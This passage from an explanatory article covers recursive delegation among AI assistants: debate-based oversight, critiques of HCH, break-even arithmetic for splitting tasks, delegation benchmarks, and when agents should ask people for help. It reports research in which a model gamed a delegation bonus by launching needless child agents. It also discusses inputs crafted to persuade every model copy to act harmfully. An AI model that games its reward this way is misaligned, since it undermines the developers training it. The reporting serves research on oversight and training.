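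0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Betting the other way also gives zero on average. The prover can't profit from the hidden mistake without knowing where it is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the average profit from false answers close to zero without needing vastly more computation than the prover. This holds only if each claim is split into few subclaims. For q subclaims, their limit on the estimator's size includes the factor q × 2³ᑫ, which is 128 for two subclaims, 16,384 for four and almost 11 billion for ten.

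#### When an honest prover wins

For the method to be useful, an honest prover also has to win. The proof of this rests on two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every question in its own argument, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If no subclaim has more than a probability ε of being wrong, then the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most

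ρ × ε

where a small ρ means a stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Somebody would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to wipe out the majority. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. A proof of ten steps that all have to be right is less stable. If one random step is wrong, each step has only a 10% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

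The value of ρ matters because the reward that the proof guarantees an honest prover shrinks with every level of the debate. With d levels, producing a useful training signal takes roughly ρᵈ debates. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

If the prover cannot find a stable argument for a true answer, it loses even though the answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method then errs by rejecting truths rather than accepting falsehoods. They suggest that an AI could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and use debate for less exact evidence. But stability usually comes from having more evidence than the conclusion needs, which takes more subclaims, and the computation the estimator needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in a split.

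The paper contains no experiments, and its proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to hope that training finds a similar estimator. The guarantees hold on average, not for every question, and assume that the person who settles the last subclaim gets it right. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, but a July 2026 revision corrected this.

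Barnes admires the mathematics but doubts that it solves the original problem. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide a mistake. The hard part was always accepting long, fragile arguments that are correct, such as most proofs, and prover-estimator debate still rejects those. However, the method does replace a vague worry about long arguments with a precise condition for trusting one.

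### Questions that nobody asks

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the trouble starts earlier, when somebody divides the task. Wentworth calls HCH, Christiano's endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, an infinite bureaucracy, and expects it to fail for the same reasons real bureaucracies do. Supporters of HCH point out that its members all want to help, but Wentworth replies that most people in real bureaucracies do too. In his view, organisations struggle because clean ways to divide a problem are rare and because non-specialists find it hard to judge specialist work.

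Adding more people can't solve the second difficulty, because someone who can't tell a real expert from a convincing fake probably can't tell who could, either. Persuasive answers also have an advantage in a large tree, whether or not they are right, because each parent assistant passes on the answers it judged convincing.

Wentworth's most serious objection concerns questions that nobody thinks to ask. If the person at the top overlooks one, the tree's answers won't reveal the gap, because only somebody who already knew the question would notice it was missing. If the person asks the tree which questions to ask, some assistant further down has to think of the missing one, and the person still can't tell whether the list is complete.

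One reply is that parents in HCH weigh what their children report and make up their own minds, rather than only giving orders. Wentworth answers that information flows upwards in real bureaucracies too. Government intelligence agencies exist to inform the people at the top, and he sees no sign that they work better than other offices. Another reply is that the root could give many teams the question as originally worded, instead of dividing it, and have other teams criticise the results, spending nearly all of its effort on finding mistakes.

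Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, thinks the comparison with bureaucracies is too hasty. In economic theory, organisations are inefficient mainly because their members want different things, whereas copies of one person want the same things. Wentworth has worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal, and says they still had a lot of trouble coordinating. He grants that AI has one advantage, which is that developers can teach one model a complicated way of working together and then copy that model, whereas a company's employees each have to learn it separately.

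The bureaucracy comparison is much stronger as a warning about oversight than as a prediction that splitting a task never helps. That prediction is wrong, because trees of assistants already do better than single ones on separable tasks. Weighing reports helps a parent when, for example, two children disagree, but not when every report is accurate and answers the wrong question. This happened in the deception test, where no subtask mentioned deception. Ought's judges had a milder form of the problem, because most of the evidence they missed wasn't in the material they were given.

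A person working alone also overlooks questions, as Wentworth accepts, so a tree has to be compared with that person rather than with perfection. In the deception test, the tree did worse than unassisted people. They were right on 42% to 83% of the questions in the three sets, although those figures include easier questions than the ones GPT-5-mini split. Giving one assistant the original question and the whole conversation would probably have avoided the worst of the failure. That is easy when a single assistant can take in everything that matters, but nobody has yet shown that it works when the material is too large for that, which is the case HCH was meant for.

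### Inputs that mislead every copy

Even with the right questions, a tree can fail because of what its assistants read. Voting among copies of a model doesn't protect against a message that would persuade every copy to do something harmful. Christiano's *security amplification* proposal aims to make such messages rarer and harder to find by splitting up the task instead.

The tree is meant to keep any assistant from seeing enough text at once to be misled by it. A parent passes on a long message in fragments. Each child answers a simple question about a few words, and the parent sees only the short answers. In one version, the person whom the assistants imitate needs to handle only the billion or so most common small questions. Nobody could test how a person would react to every possible long message, but 1,000 computers could work through a billion short questions in 12 days, at one second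 per question.

Wei Dai objected that people can't use much of what they know when they see only a fragment of a task. A fluent translator reads a whole sentence and understands it, often without being able to say how. If one person handles each word and others combine the results by rules, most of that skill is lost. Working out what a user wants takes the same kind of skill. An assistant that sees only five words of a request may not notice the request is ambiguous, so a tree built this way would tend to take its instructions too literally.

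Christiano accepted that the tree would lose some abilities, but hoped it could make up for the loss by learning from outside sources, such as books or human experts. Wei Dai replied that the same problem arises when the assistants study those sources. If they study them in large pieces, a misleading passage can affect every assistant, and if they study them in small pieces, they lose the knowledge they were looking for.

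Ought's experiment with film reviews gives some support to Wei Dai's side. The judges saw quotations of about 200 characters, and several false claims passed because the quotations were ironic or figurative in a way that only the full review made clear. Those quotations were much longer than the fragments security amplification would need.

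## When should an assistant hand work down?

An assistant should hand work down if the children's merged results are more likely to be right than its own attempt, by enough to justify the extra computation. Suppose an assistant succeeds at a task 60% of the time when it works alone. It could instead split the task into three subtasks, all of which have to succeed. If it merges three right results correctly 97% of the time, and each child succeeds with probability c, independently of the others, the split succeeds with probability 0.97 × c³. This is higher than 60% only if c is above about 85%.

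In general, let p be the assistant's own chance of success, m the chance of a correct merge and k the number of subtasks. Splitting wins, before cost, if

c > (p / m)^(1/k)

If each child succeeds 95% of the time, the split works 83% of the time. If each child succeeds 80% of the time, the split works only 50% of the time, and the assistant should do the task itself, even though each child is more likely to succeed at its piece than the assistant is at the whole task.

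### How the break-even point moves

Giving a child a smaller task is not enough to reach 85%. Suppose the assistant alone would succeed 60% of the time at a long series of equally risky steps, and each of three children does a third of them. Each child then succeeds 84% of the time, since 0.84³ is about 0.60. All three succeed 60% of the time, as often as the assistant would alone, and the merge lowers this to 58%. Splitting helps only if it makes the steps more reliable. A fresh context window can do this, and so can a brief that turns an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones.

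Better children strengthen the case for splitting if the parent's own ability stays the same. But the children are often copies of the parent, so a better model also does better alone. If the assistant's own success rate rises from 60% to 90%, the success rate its children need for splitting to match it rises from 85% to 97.5%. If the assistant succeeds alone more than 97% of the time, splitting can't do better, because the merge alone fails more often than the assistant would.

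A split must improve accuracy by even more to be worthwhile once token use is counted. Say a direct attempt uses one unit of tokens and a split uses four, roughly the ratio in Anthropic's token figures. If each child succeeds 95% of the time, splitting uses three extra units to raise the chance of a right answer by 23 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than about 13 units. A tight budget can abruptly change which option is better. An assistant with three units left might finish two of the three subtasks and have nothing to merge, while a direct attempt would still succeed 60% of the time.

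The assistant could also spend the money on a second attempt. If it can recognise a right answer, and a failed attempt does no damage, two independent attempts succeed 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time. This is slightly better than splitting the task among children that each succeed 95% of the time, and costs half as much.

The condition gets much stricter as the tree gets deeper. The next table is for a tree in which every assistant above the bottom level splits its task into three and merges the results correctly 97% of the time. The last column gives the success rate each worker at the bottom needs for the whole tree to succeed more than 60% of the time.

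| Depth | Merges | Workers at the bottom | Success rate each worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 85% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 96% |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 40 | 81 | impossible |

At depth 4, all 40 merges succeed only 30% of the time, so even perfect workers couldn't match one assistant working alone. Deep trees make sense when a direct attempt is very likely to fail. If the assistant alone succeeded only 5% of the time, each worker at depth 3 would need a 91% success rate to match it, rather than 99.6%.

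Each child can apply the same test to its own piece, so some branches of the tree can be deeper than others. A child that would succeed 80% of the time alone should split its piece again if its own children can each succeed more than 94% of the time. If they manage 98%, the child's success rate rises to 91%. If all three children do this, the original task succeeds 74% of the time instead of 50%, and splitting it becomes worthwhile after all. A child that already succeeds 95% of the time would need its own children to succeed 99.3% of the time, so it should usually do the work itself.

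### Written rules and habits

No assistant knows these probabilities exactly, and most products rely on written instructions instead of asking it to estimate them. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions of one coding agent. Under these instructions, the parent must first decide what to do itself right away. It should delegate a subtask that is easy enough for a child and can run alongside its own work, but not one whose result it needs for its next step. Two children should not edit the same code or work on the same unresolved question.

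These instructions deal mostly with time and interference. A parent that would only wait for its child gains no speed by delegating, but it might gain accuracy because the child has a fresh context window. The instructions don't mention this possible benefit. They also leave the model to judge what counts as "easy enough", which is the hardest judgement.

Models differ widely in how often they hand work down. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, Claude Fable 5 started child agents in 89% of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in 12–13% of runs. The paper found no link between how much a model delegated and how much it gained from the program that allowed delegation. With that program, the scores of the two heaviest delegators, Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, changed by less than a point. The paper therefore attributes heavy delegation to the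 models' preferences rather than its benefits.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that coding agents tend to delegate more on harder tasks. The LoopsBench benchmark strongly influences this result, accounting for 15% of the hard tasks but 63% of the child agents started on hard tasks. On another benchmark, RepoZero, Claude Code did not consistently delegate more on harder tasks. Codex usually peaked at one to three child agents running at once, even on hard tasks.

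A robotics experiment is a more direct test, because the researchers knew how good the helper was. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot in 26 tasks. Astra could move the arms itself or temporarily hand control to a smaller model trained on robot movements. Astra alone succeeded 46.7% of the time, the smaller model alone 49.2%, and the two together 56.0%. Delegation also cut the tokens Astra used per success by more than half.

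But the pair did worse than if the better of the two had done each task alone. Astra gave the smaller model most of the work even on tasks where that model rarely succeeded. Handoffs also caused trouble because the smaller model always received the original instruction rather than Astra's current subgoal, and because objects often fell when Astra took back control without keeping the gripper closed. Stojanovska and colleagues likewise concluded from their search experiments that agents need to be better calibrated about when to delegate.

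### Trying first

An assistant can try a task first and hand work down only if it fails, so it doesn't have to predict whether it will succeed. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that works this way. A model attempts the whole task and then reports whether it succeeded. If it reports failure, a planner splits the task into a few steps, usually three to five, and each step goes through the same procedure. The splitting stops when every step succeeds or the tree of subtasks reaches its maximum depth.

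One task was to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. Finding the mug might take one action or twenty, and no planner can know which in advance. If the model fails to find it, the planner can split the search into looking on the countertop *or* looking in the cabinet. The "or" means one success is enough, so the system looks in the cabinet only if the countertop has no mug. The break-even rule above assumes that every subtask has to succeed, so it is too strict for a search like this.

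The table gives success rates with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2022, in three text-based environments.

| Method | Household tasks | Online shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never split | 43.3% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| Split once, before starting | 43.3% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| Try the whole task again | 47.8% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Split only after failure | 71.6% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

Splitting every shopping task in advance nearly halved the success rate, while splitting only the failed ones raised it. The system also adjusted its depth to the task, averaging 1.9 levels (counting the first attempt as one) for items that took two levels of crafting and 2.8 for items that took three. Current models can do many of these tasks directly, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

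Trying first can also save money. With the costs used earlier, it costs an average of 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6 units, compared with 4 for splitting every time. If splitting still worked on 83% of the tasks where the direct attempt failed, the assistant would succeed on 93% of tasks overall. The real figure would probably be lower, since those tasks tend to be harder.

The method depends on the assistant noticing its failures. In this example, an assistant that noticed fewer than about 70% of them would do worse than one that split every task from the start. Prasad and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 judged its success well in their environments, where the text on the screen showed whether an action had worked. They warned that models judge their own answers less reliably in other settings. Writing a research report provides no such feedback, and a model that has misunderstood the question may accept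 a wrong answer. Trying first is also a poor choice when a failed attempt does damage, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

### Splitting where little has to cross

An assistant can also use the structure of the work to decide when to hand it down. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew each finished run as a network in which every step is a point, with an arrow to each later step that needed its result. An arrow is a *bridge* if removing it would split the network in two. A bridge is a good place to hand work over because only one result has to cross it.

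Yuan and colleagues proved that a split at a bridge never increases the amount of earlier text that the agents have to read, provided the whole run is known in advance. In a run of ten equally long steps, a single agent reads everything before each step, which makes 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 steps' worth of text. If two agents do five steps each, they read 10 apiece. If the second also needs one result from the first at every step, that adds 5, for a total of 25. The proof leaves out the work of writing briefs and the option of summarising, which would reduce the single agent's reading too.

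The network is visible only after the run ends, so the agent has to guess where the bridges will be. Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE, which makes this guess as it works and starts a child only where it expects a bridge. The child can look up other agents' results when it needs them. The table compares SAIGE with a single agent and three other splitting methods, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Other splitting methods | SAIGE |
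|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole program) | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

In coding runs, which had few bridges, the other methods always did worse than a single agent. SAIGE mostly avoided this by splitting the work less. Research and everyday tasks had more bridges, and SAIGE did best on both. The results with GPT-5.6 Luna were similar, except that the single agent also kept a small lead on NL2Repo.

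SAIGE's guesses were far from perfect, with an F1 score (which combines missed bridges and false alarms) of 0.66 out of 1 on the everyday tasks. False alarms seemed to do more harm than missed bridges, because a child could wait for information that never came. But Yuan and colleagues measured the harm by score per token, which falls with every needless child even if the answer is just as good.

*MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, includes a hand-made plan as an example of well-placed splits. The plan turns a group of research papers into a spreadsheet and a slide presentation. First, two children look at the instructions and the available papers. Then five children read one paper each and return short records. Finally, two children use those records to write the spreadsheet and the presentation at the same time. Children in the same wave don't depend on each other's work, and only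 short results pass from one wave to the next.

### When a second level helps

The everyday tasks had an average of 2.8 bridges, which would divide a task into about four pieces. SAIGE did best with four agents, including the root. With four agents, raising the maximum recursion depth from 1 to 2 to 3 lowered its score from 71.8 to 66.4 to 63.2 on everyday tasks, and from 55.2 to 54.9 to 52.2 on the research benchmark.

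This is a narrow test of depth, because the limit on the number of agents stayed the same and a deeper tree could only rearrange them. With four agents, a tree of depth 3 has to be a single line in which each agent hands work to the next. Scores also fell with six agents, but six are still too few for a tree that splits widely at several levels.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reports another negative result. It is a small attempt to reproduce the work on recursive language models, which keep a long input in a Python variable. Wang tested DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on OOLONG, where the answer depends on almost everything in a long text, and on a simpler test, where the model has to find one detail hidden in a long text.

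| Model and test | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, hidden detail | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, hidden detail | 100% | 90% | 90% |

One level of recursion raised DeepSeek's score from 0% to 42.1%. Wang notes that DeepSeek alone had found the answers but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of giving the answers in the required form. The recursive program may therefore have helped DeepSeek follow the format rather than reason, which weakens the result as an argument for recursion. Kimi K2, which had no trouble with the format, did much better without recursion.

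At the second level, some runs also kept starting new calls to check answers they already had. One spent more than 12 minutes on a question about how often two labels appeared. On the hidden-detail test, DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds alone to 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 at depth 2. In one of these runs, the model had to find some "magic numbers" in the text. It instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and come from its training.

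Wang ran each test once, on 20 questions. The drop between depths 1 and 2 on OOLONG was less than two questions for DeepSeek and one for Kimi, so it could easily be chance. DeepSeek's drop from 20 right answers to 14 on the hidden detail is harder to attribute to chance. In the original experiments, a second level also hurt a weaker model but not GPT-5. Yang and colleagues' proof that deep recursion is more powerful doesn't conflict with these results, since it assumes a model that carries out every step perfectly.

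Neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 was trained in this kind of recursion. Wang suggested training models for it and giving them a better way to stop.

### Training only the parent

A model can learn when to delegate if its developers treat delegating as one more action it can take. *From Delegation to Coordination* describes a research agent that learns to choose at each step between searching the web itself and sending out child agents. Its own search results go straight into its context window, while a child returns only a checked report. The agent therefore also learns which material it needs in full.

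When Moonshot AI taught Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 children, it trained only the parent, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The children were earlier versions of the model, kept fixed during training. When a team fails, the final score doesn't show whether the parent wrote a bad brief or a child misread a web page, so training them all might correct the wrong assistant. If the children stay fixed, the parent can learn what they can do and adjust its briefs accordingly.

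Moonshot rewarded the parent using the formula

reward = λ₁ × (starting children) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of two bonuses. Without the first bonus, the parent tended to settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. A beginner at delegation gets poor results from it, so it stops before it has learned to do it well. But a bonus for starting children tempts the parent to start many of them without dividing the task sensibly. The second bonus, for finished subtasks, was meant to prevent this. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero during training, so that in the end only the result counted.

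It also limited the length of each run, counting only what it called *critical steps*. For each stage, these are the parent's steps plus those of the slowest child. This gives the parent a reason to divide work evenly, but not to reduce the total amount.

Delegation raised K2.5's score on the BrowseComp search test from 60.6 to 78.4. A single K2.5 agent that discarded old material when its context window filled up scored 74.9, so much of the gain came from keeping the window clear. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, delegation raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0, and with delegation, K2.5 reached a given score three to four and a half times as fast as a single agent. Moonshot had chosen training tasks that suited parallel work, so these results don't show how well K2.5 recognises tasks it should do alone. K2.5's children couldn't delegate, so the training covered only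 trees of depth 1.

### Training every assistant in the tree

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained one model to work at every position in a tree. The same model had to learn to write briefs, carry them out, and merge the results, and its children could delegate further. Each assistant, from the root to the bottom, received the reward

R = s + λ × (average s of its children)

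where s is its success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of a delegation bonus. With a λ of 0.4, an assistant that succeeds while two of its three children succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. One that fails although all its children succeed gets 0.4.

Rewarding each assistant for its own task solves much of the problem that led Moonshot to leave its children untrained. A child that does its job well gets a good reward even if the root fails. The small tasks are also practice for the large ones, because the model can succeed at small tasks long before it can solve the whole task.

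A tree usually has many more assistants at the bottom than at the top. If each assistant hands down three subtasks, a tree of depth 2 has one root, three children and nine grandchildren. The grandchildren provide 9 of the 13 training examples, so if every example counted equally, the model would learn little about being a root. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave each depth the same total weight. In this tree, the root counts as much as the three children together or the nine grandchildren together.

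Both choices helped. After 100 rounds of training on a crafting game, the full method solved 89% of the test tasks. It solved 75% without equal weight for each depth, 79% when every child received the root's reward instead of its own, and 61% with both changes.

#### Hard crafting tasks

In the crafting game, the agent has to make an item from ingredients, many of which it has to make first. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on medium tasks, which need four to six levels of crafting. They then tested it on easy tasks with two or three levels and hard ones with seven to nine. For comparison, they trained the same model to work alone. The table gives success rates with a small context window and with one large enough for every task.

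| Difficulty | Alone, small window | Recursive, small window | Alone, large window | Recursive, large window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Medium | 17% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| Hard | 0% | 88% | 20% | 88% |

A likely reason for the gap between 88% and 20% is that a hard item contains medium ones. The single agent faced a longer task than any in its training, while most assistants in the tree faced tasks of a familiar size. Lack of space can't explain the gap, because the large window had room for everything.

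The single agent still did worse than the tree when given more attempts. Gandhi and colleagues gave it 25 tries at each hard task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded. It solved only 48%, while using about twice as many steps as the tree. In the worked example at the start, a second try was as good as a split, but that assumed independent attempts, and trying again doesn't help if a model fails for the same reason every time.

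The game made the decision to delegate unusually easy. The agent could look up how many levels of crafting an item needed, and its instructions strongly recommended delegating the intermediate ingredients. Each assistant in the tree also had only 25 steps, while the single agent needed an average of 252 for the hard tasks that both it and the tree solved. An assistant therefore had to delegate to finish a long task.

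#### Long transcripts and web research

The other two benchmarks were closer to real work. Oolong-Real consists of questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The recursive agent scored 0.320 on it and the single agent scored 0.203, but this comparison is biased towards recursion. In training, the context window was too small for a whole transcript, so the single agent learned to search for keywords. It still did so in the test, although its window of 256,000 tokens was large enough to read every transcript in the comparison.

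The questions in DeepDive have parts that depend on each other. To name the year of a film, for example, the agent first has to identify a historic state in Southeast Asia, then its last ruler, then a legend connected with him. The recursive agent answered 40% of the questions and the single agent 24%. The test had only 50 questions, so the difference is eight answers and could be due to chance.

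Whether recursion saved time depended on whether the children could work in parallel. The comparisons cover only tasks that both agents solved:

| Benchmark | Steps, alone | Steps, recursive | Seconds, alone | Seconds, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting | 252 | 694 | 180 | 73 |
| Oolong-Real | 7 | 62 | 13 | 175 |
| DeepDive | 5 | 121 | 13 | 233 |

In the crafting game, 84% of the children ran at the same time as others, and the tree finished hard tasks about 2.5 times as fast as the single agent, even though it took more steps. On DeepDive, only 1.6% of the children ran at the same time as others, because each question depended on the previous answer, and the tree was about 18 times slower. The tree was also slower on Oolong-Real, but there the single agent was fast only because it skipped most of the text.

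#### Paying for needless children

For their main results, Gandhi and colleagues used the delegation bonus only on Oolong-Real. They set λ to zero for the crafting game and DeepDive because the untrained model already delegated enough to learn from.

They also tested a bonus that depends on the number of successful children rather than their success rate. The model learned to start large numbers of children on easy tasks that nobody needed, because this earned more reward. With a λ of 0.4, an assistant that fails its task but starts ten children on trivial ones gets a reward of 4, while an assistant that does its task alone gets 1. Training became slower and slower, and after 40 rounds the success rate collapsed.

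A bonus for the children's success rate can never exceed 0.4, no matter how many children there are, so an assistant that delegates and fails always gets less reward than one that succeeds alone. Training was stable with this version. A smaller loophole remains, because an assistant that could finish alone for a reward of 1 can get 1.4 by giving a child one trivial task. Moonshot closed the same kind of loophole by phasing out its bonuses.

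#### Learning when to work alone

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that their method teaches a model when to delegate and how much. Tree depth partly supports this. In the crafting game, trees grew deeper as the tasks got harder, and on Oolong-Real almost all successful runs stopped at depth 1, which is enough to cut a transcript into pieces.

There is much weaker evidence that recursive agents learn when not to delegate. On the DeepDive questions that both agents answered correctly, the recursive agent's trees had an average maximum depth of 2.9, and it used 28 times as many tokens as the single agent. It evidently hadn't learned to recognise questions it could answer in five steps. On an easier task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, recursion sped up early training, but the two agents ended up equally good.

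Delegation can cost less than using a single agent. On hard crafting tasks, the tree used 1.2 million tokens and the single agent used 8.6 million. Almost all of the single agent's tokens came from rereading its own history, and storing earlier computations can make that rereading much cheaper. The tree wrote nearly three times as many new tokens, so which method is cheaper depends on the prices of reread and newly written tokens.

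The reward doesn't penalize computation. When λ is zero, an assistant that succeeds alone gets the same score as one that succeeds with a hundred helpers, so training doesn't favor the one that uses less computation. Subtracting a small amount for every token a tree uses would bring the reward closer to the break-even rule, in which a split must be worth the extra computation. Gandhi and colleagues didn't try this, but they recommend that future tests measure how efficiently agents use computation as well as how often they succeed. They also trained a separate model for each benchmark, mostly on subtasks that were smaller versions of the original task. A coding agent has to choose between searching, testing, writing and checking within a single project, and no one has yet tested whether a delegation policy learned on one kind of work carries over to another.

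## When should an assistant ask a person for help?

A help request can be for information or for permission. An assistant that lacks a fact can search for it, guess, or ask, but one that lacks permission has to ask or leave the action undone, because searching can't produce an approval the user hasn't given. A parent assistant may well have the missing fact, since it has usually seen more of the user's request, but it can't approve an action reserved for the user unless the user has given it that authority.

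If one of the reviewer's checkers wants to know which version of Python the program uses, it can look in the project's files and, if the answer isn't there, ask the reviewer. But perhaps only the user knows whether the program should accept an empty file at all. And if the checker wants to run a test that would wipe a shared database, it needs the user's approval, even if the reviewer is sure the database doesn't matter.

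### Search, ask or keep working

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out when agents should ask for information if several of them share one person. In the paper's example, a manager has several agents, each handling a different purchase. One agent doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept, though earlier orders may record it.

In each period, the agent can either search the old orders or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as calculating each supplier's total price. It can also send the manager a question, which waits until the manager is free. Meanwhile, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

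Let p be the probability that the old orders contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the chance that the fact is in the records, that k searches missed it, and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that k searches fail for any reason. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the next search succeeds is 0.15/0.7, or 21%, and after two it is 0.075/0.55, or 14%. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't in the records.

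An agent whose question is waiting, and which has no other work, should keep searching as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the manager's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the chance that the manager is free in any given period. The average wait is therefore 1/a periods. If η and w are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%. With the p and α used above, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

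The agent should search longer before asking a person when the penalty for interrupting them is higher. With these numbers, it should ask at once for a penalty of 1.5 or less, after three failed searches for a penalty of 8, and after six for a penalty of 60.

#### Why other work can make it better to ask sooner

Wang and colleagues proved that an agent with plenty of other work sometimes should not put off its question. Suppose that an interruption, an answer and a period of delay each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, the manager is free half the time, and one search has a 50% chance of answering the question.

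An agent with no other work should search first, which costs 3.1 on average, compared with 3.3 for asking first. If the agent also has one period of other work, asking first costs slightly less (3.55, compared with 3.60), because the agent can work while it waits for the manager's answer but not while it searches. However, asking first also raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%.

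When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the manager in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined. Developers therefore can't tell whether an agent uses a person's time well just by counting its questions.

#### Whose question comes first

Wang and colleagues proved that when several questions are waiting, no method of scoring each one for urgency and answering the highest-scoring one is always optimal if each score depends only on the asking agent's own task.

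Their example has three agents that can do nothing until they get an answer. A's task is urgent, but A has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. B's task is less urgent, and B has only a 10% chance of finding its answer there. C's task is the least urgent, and only the manager knows the answer. The table shows the expected total cost depending on whose question the manager answers first.

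| Waiting agents | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

With only agents A and B, the manager should answer A, because delaying A carries a high penalty. When C joins, the manager should answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer, leaving the manager free to help C in the next period. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based on each task alone can't rank A first in one case and B first in the other.

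For every pair of agents, Wang and colleagues calculate how much sharing one person increases their combined penalty compared with having one each. If two agents can only wait, with delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is free half the time, the less urgent agent waits two extra periods, so sharing adds 2. The policy sums these increases and chooses the actions with the lowest estimated total.

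In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was 18% lower than the cost of always asking about the most urgent unresolved task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Most of that reduction came from weighing searches against questions sensibly, since a policy that did this for each agent separately, ignoring the others, had a cost only about 1% higher. The benefit of coordination grew with the number of agents, from 2% with four tasks to 12% with 48.

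#### When the answer is wrong

In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct, and agents never act on a guess. In practice, answers can mislead. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test with simulated users, an agent asked which year a request referred to. All four users said 2025 or 2026, but the website's data were for 2024, and the agent failed every time. If the agent had looked at the website first, it could have asked a better question or offered the user the available year.

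### Forty assistants and one person

Wang and colleagues' agents work on separate tasks, but the assistants in a task tree work on parts of the same task. Several may therefore need the same fact, and a wrong guess by one can spoil the work of others. The numbers that follow are a hypothetical example.

A rule for asking for help that suits one assistant overloads the user when every assistant in a tree follows it. Suppose each assistant asks the user a question 5% of the time. A single assistant then asks one question every 20 tasks on average, while a tree of 40 asks two per task and a tree of 121 asks six. If the assistants ask independently, the smaller tree interrupts the user at least once in 87% of tasks, and the larger one in almost all of them.

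Making every assistant ask less often is a poor solution, because a wrong guess near the root spoils much more work than one near the bottom. If the root of the 40-assistant tree misunderstands the task, all 40 may have to start again, whereas a worker at the bottom that misunderstands its part wastes only its own effort.

A better rule compares the work at risk with the cost of asking. Let g be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, s the number of assistants whose work would be wasted, including its own, and h the cost of a question, measured in assistants' work. The assistant should ask if

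g × s > h

The table applies this rule to the tree of 40, where every assistant above the bottom level has three children. It assumes that a question burdens the user as much as the work of two assistants does.

| Depth | Assistants | Work wasted by a wrong guess | Ask if the guess is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 15% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 1 | never |

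This assumes that somebody notices the wrong guess and has the branch redone. If nobody does, a guess at the bottom can ruin the final answer as much as one at the root. A worker that guesses should say so in its result so that its parent can check. The rule also applies only to missing information. An unauthorised payment does the same harm at any depth, so being near the bottom is never a reason to guess about permission.

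#### Asking the parent first

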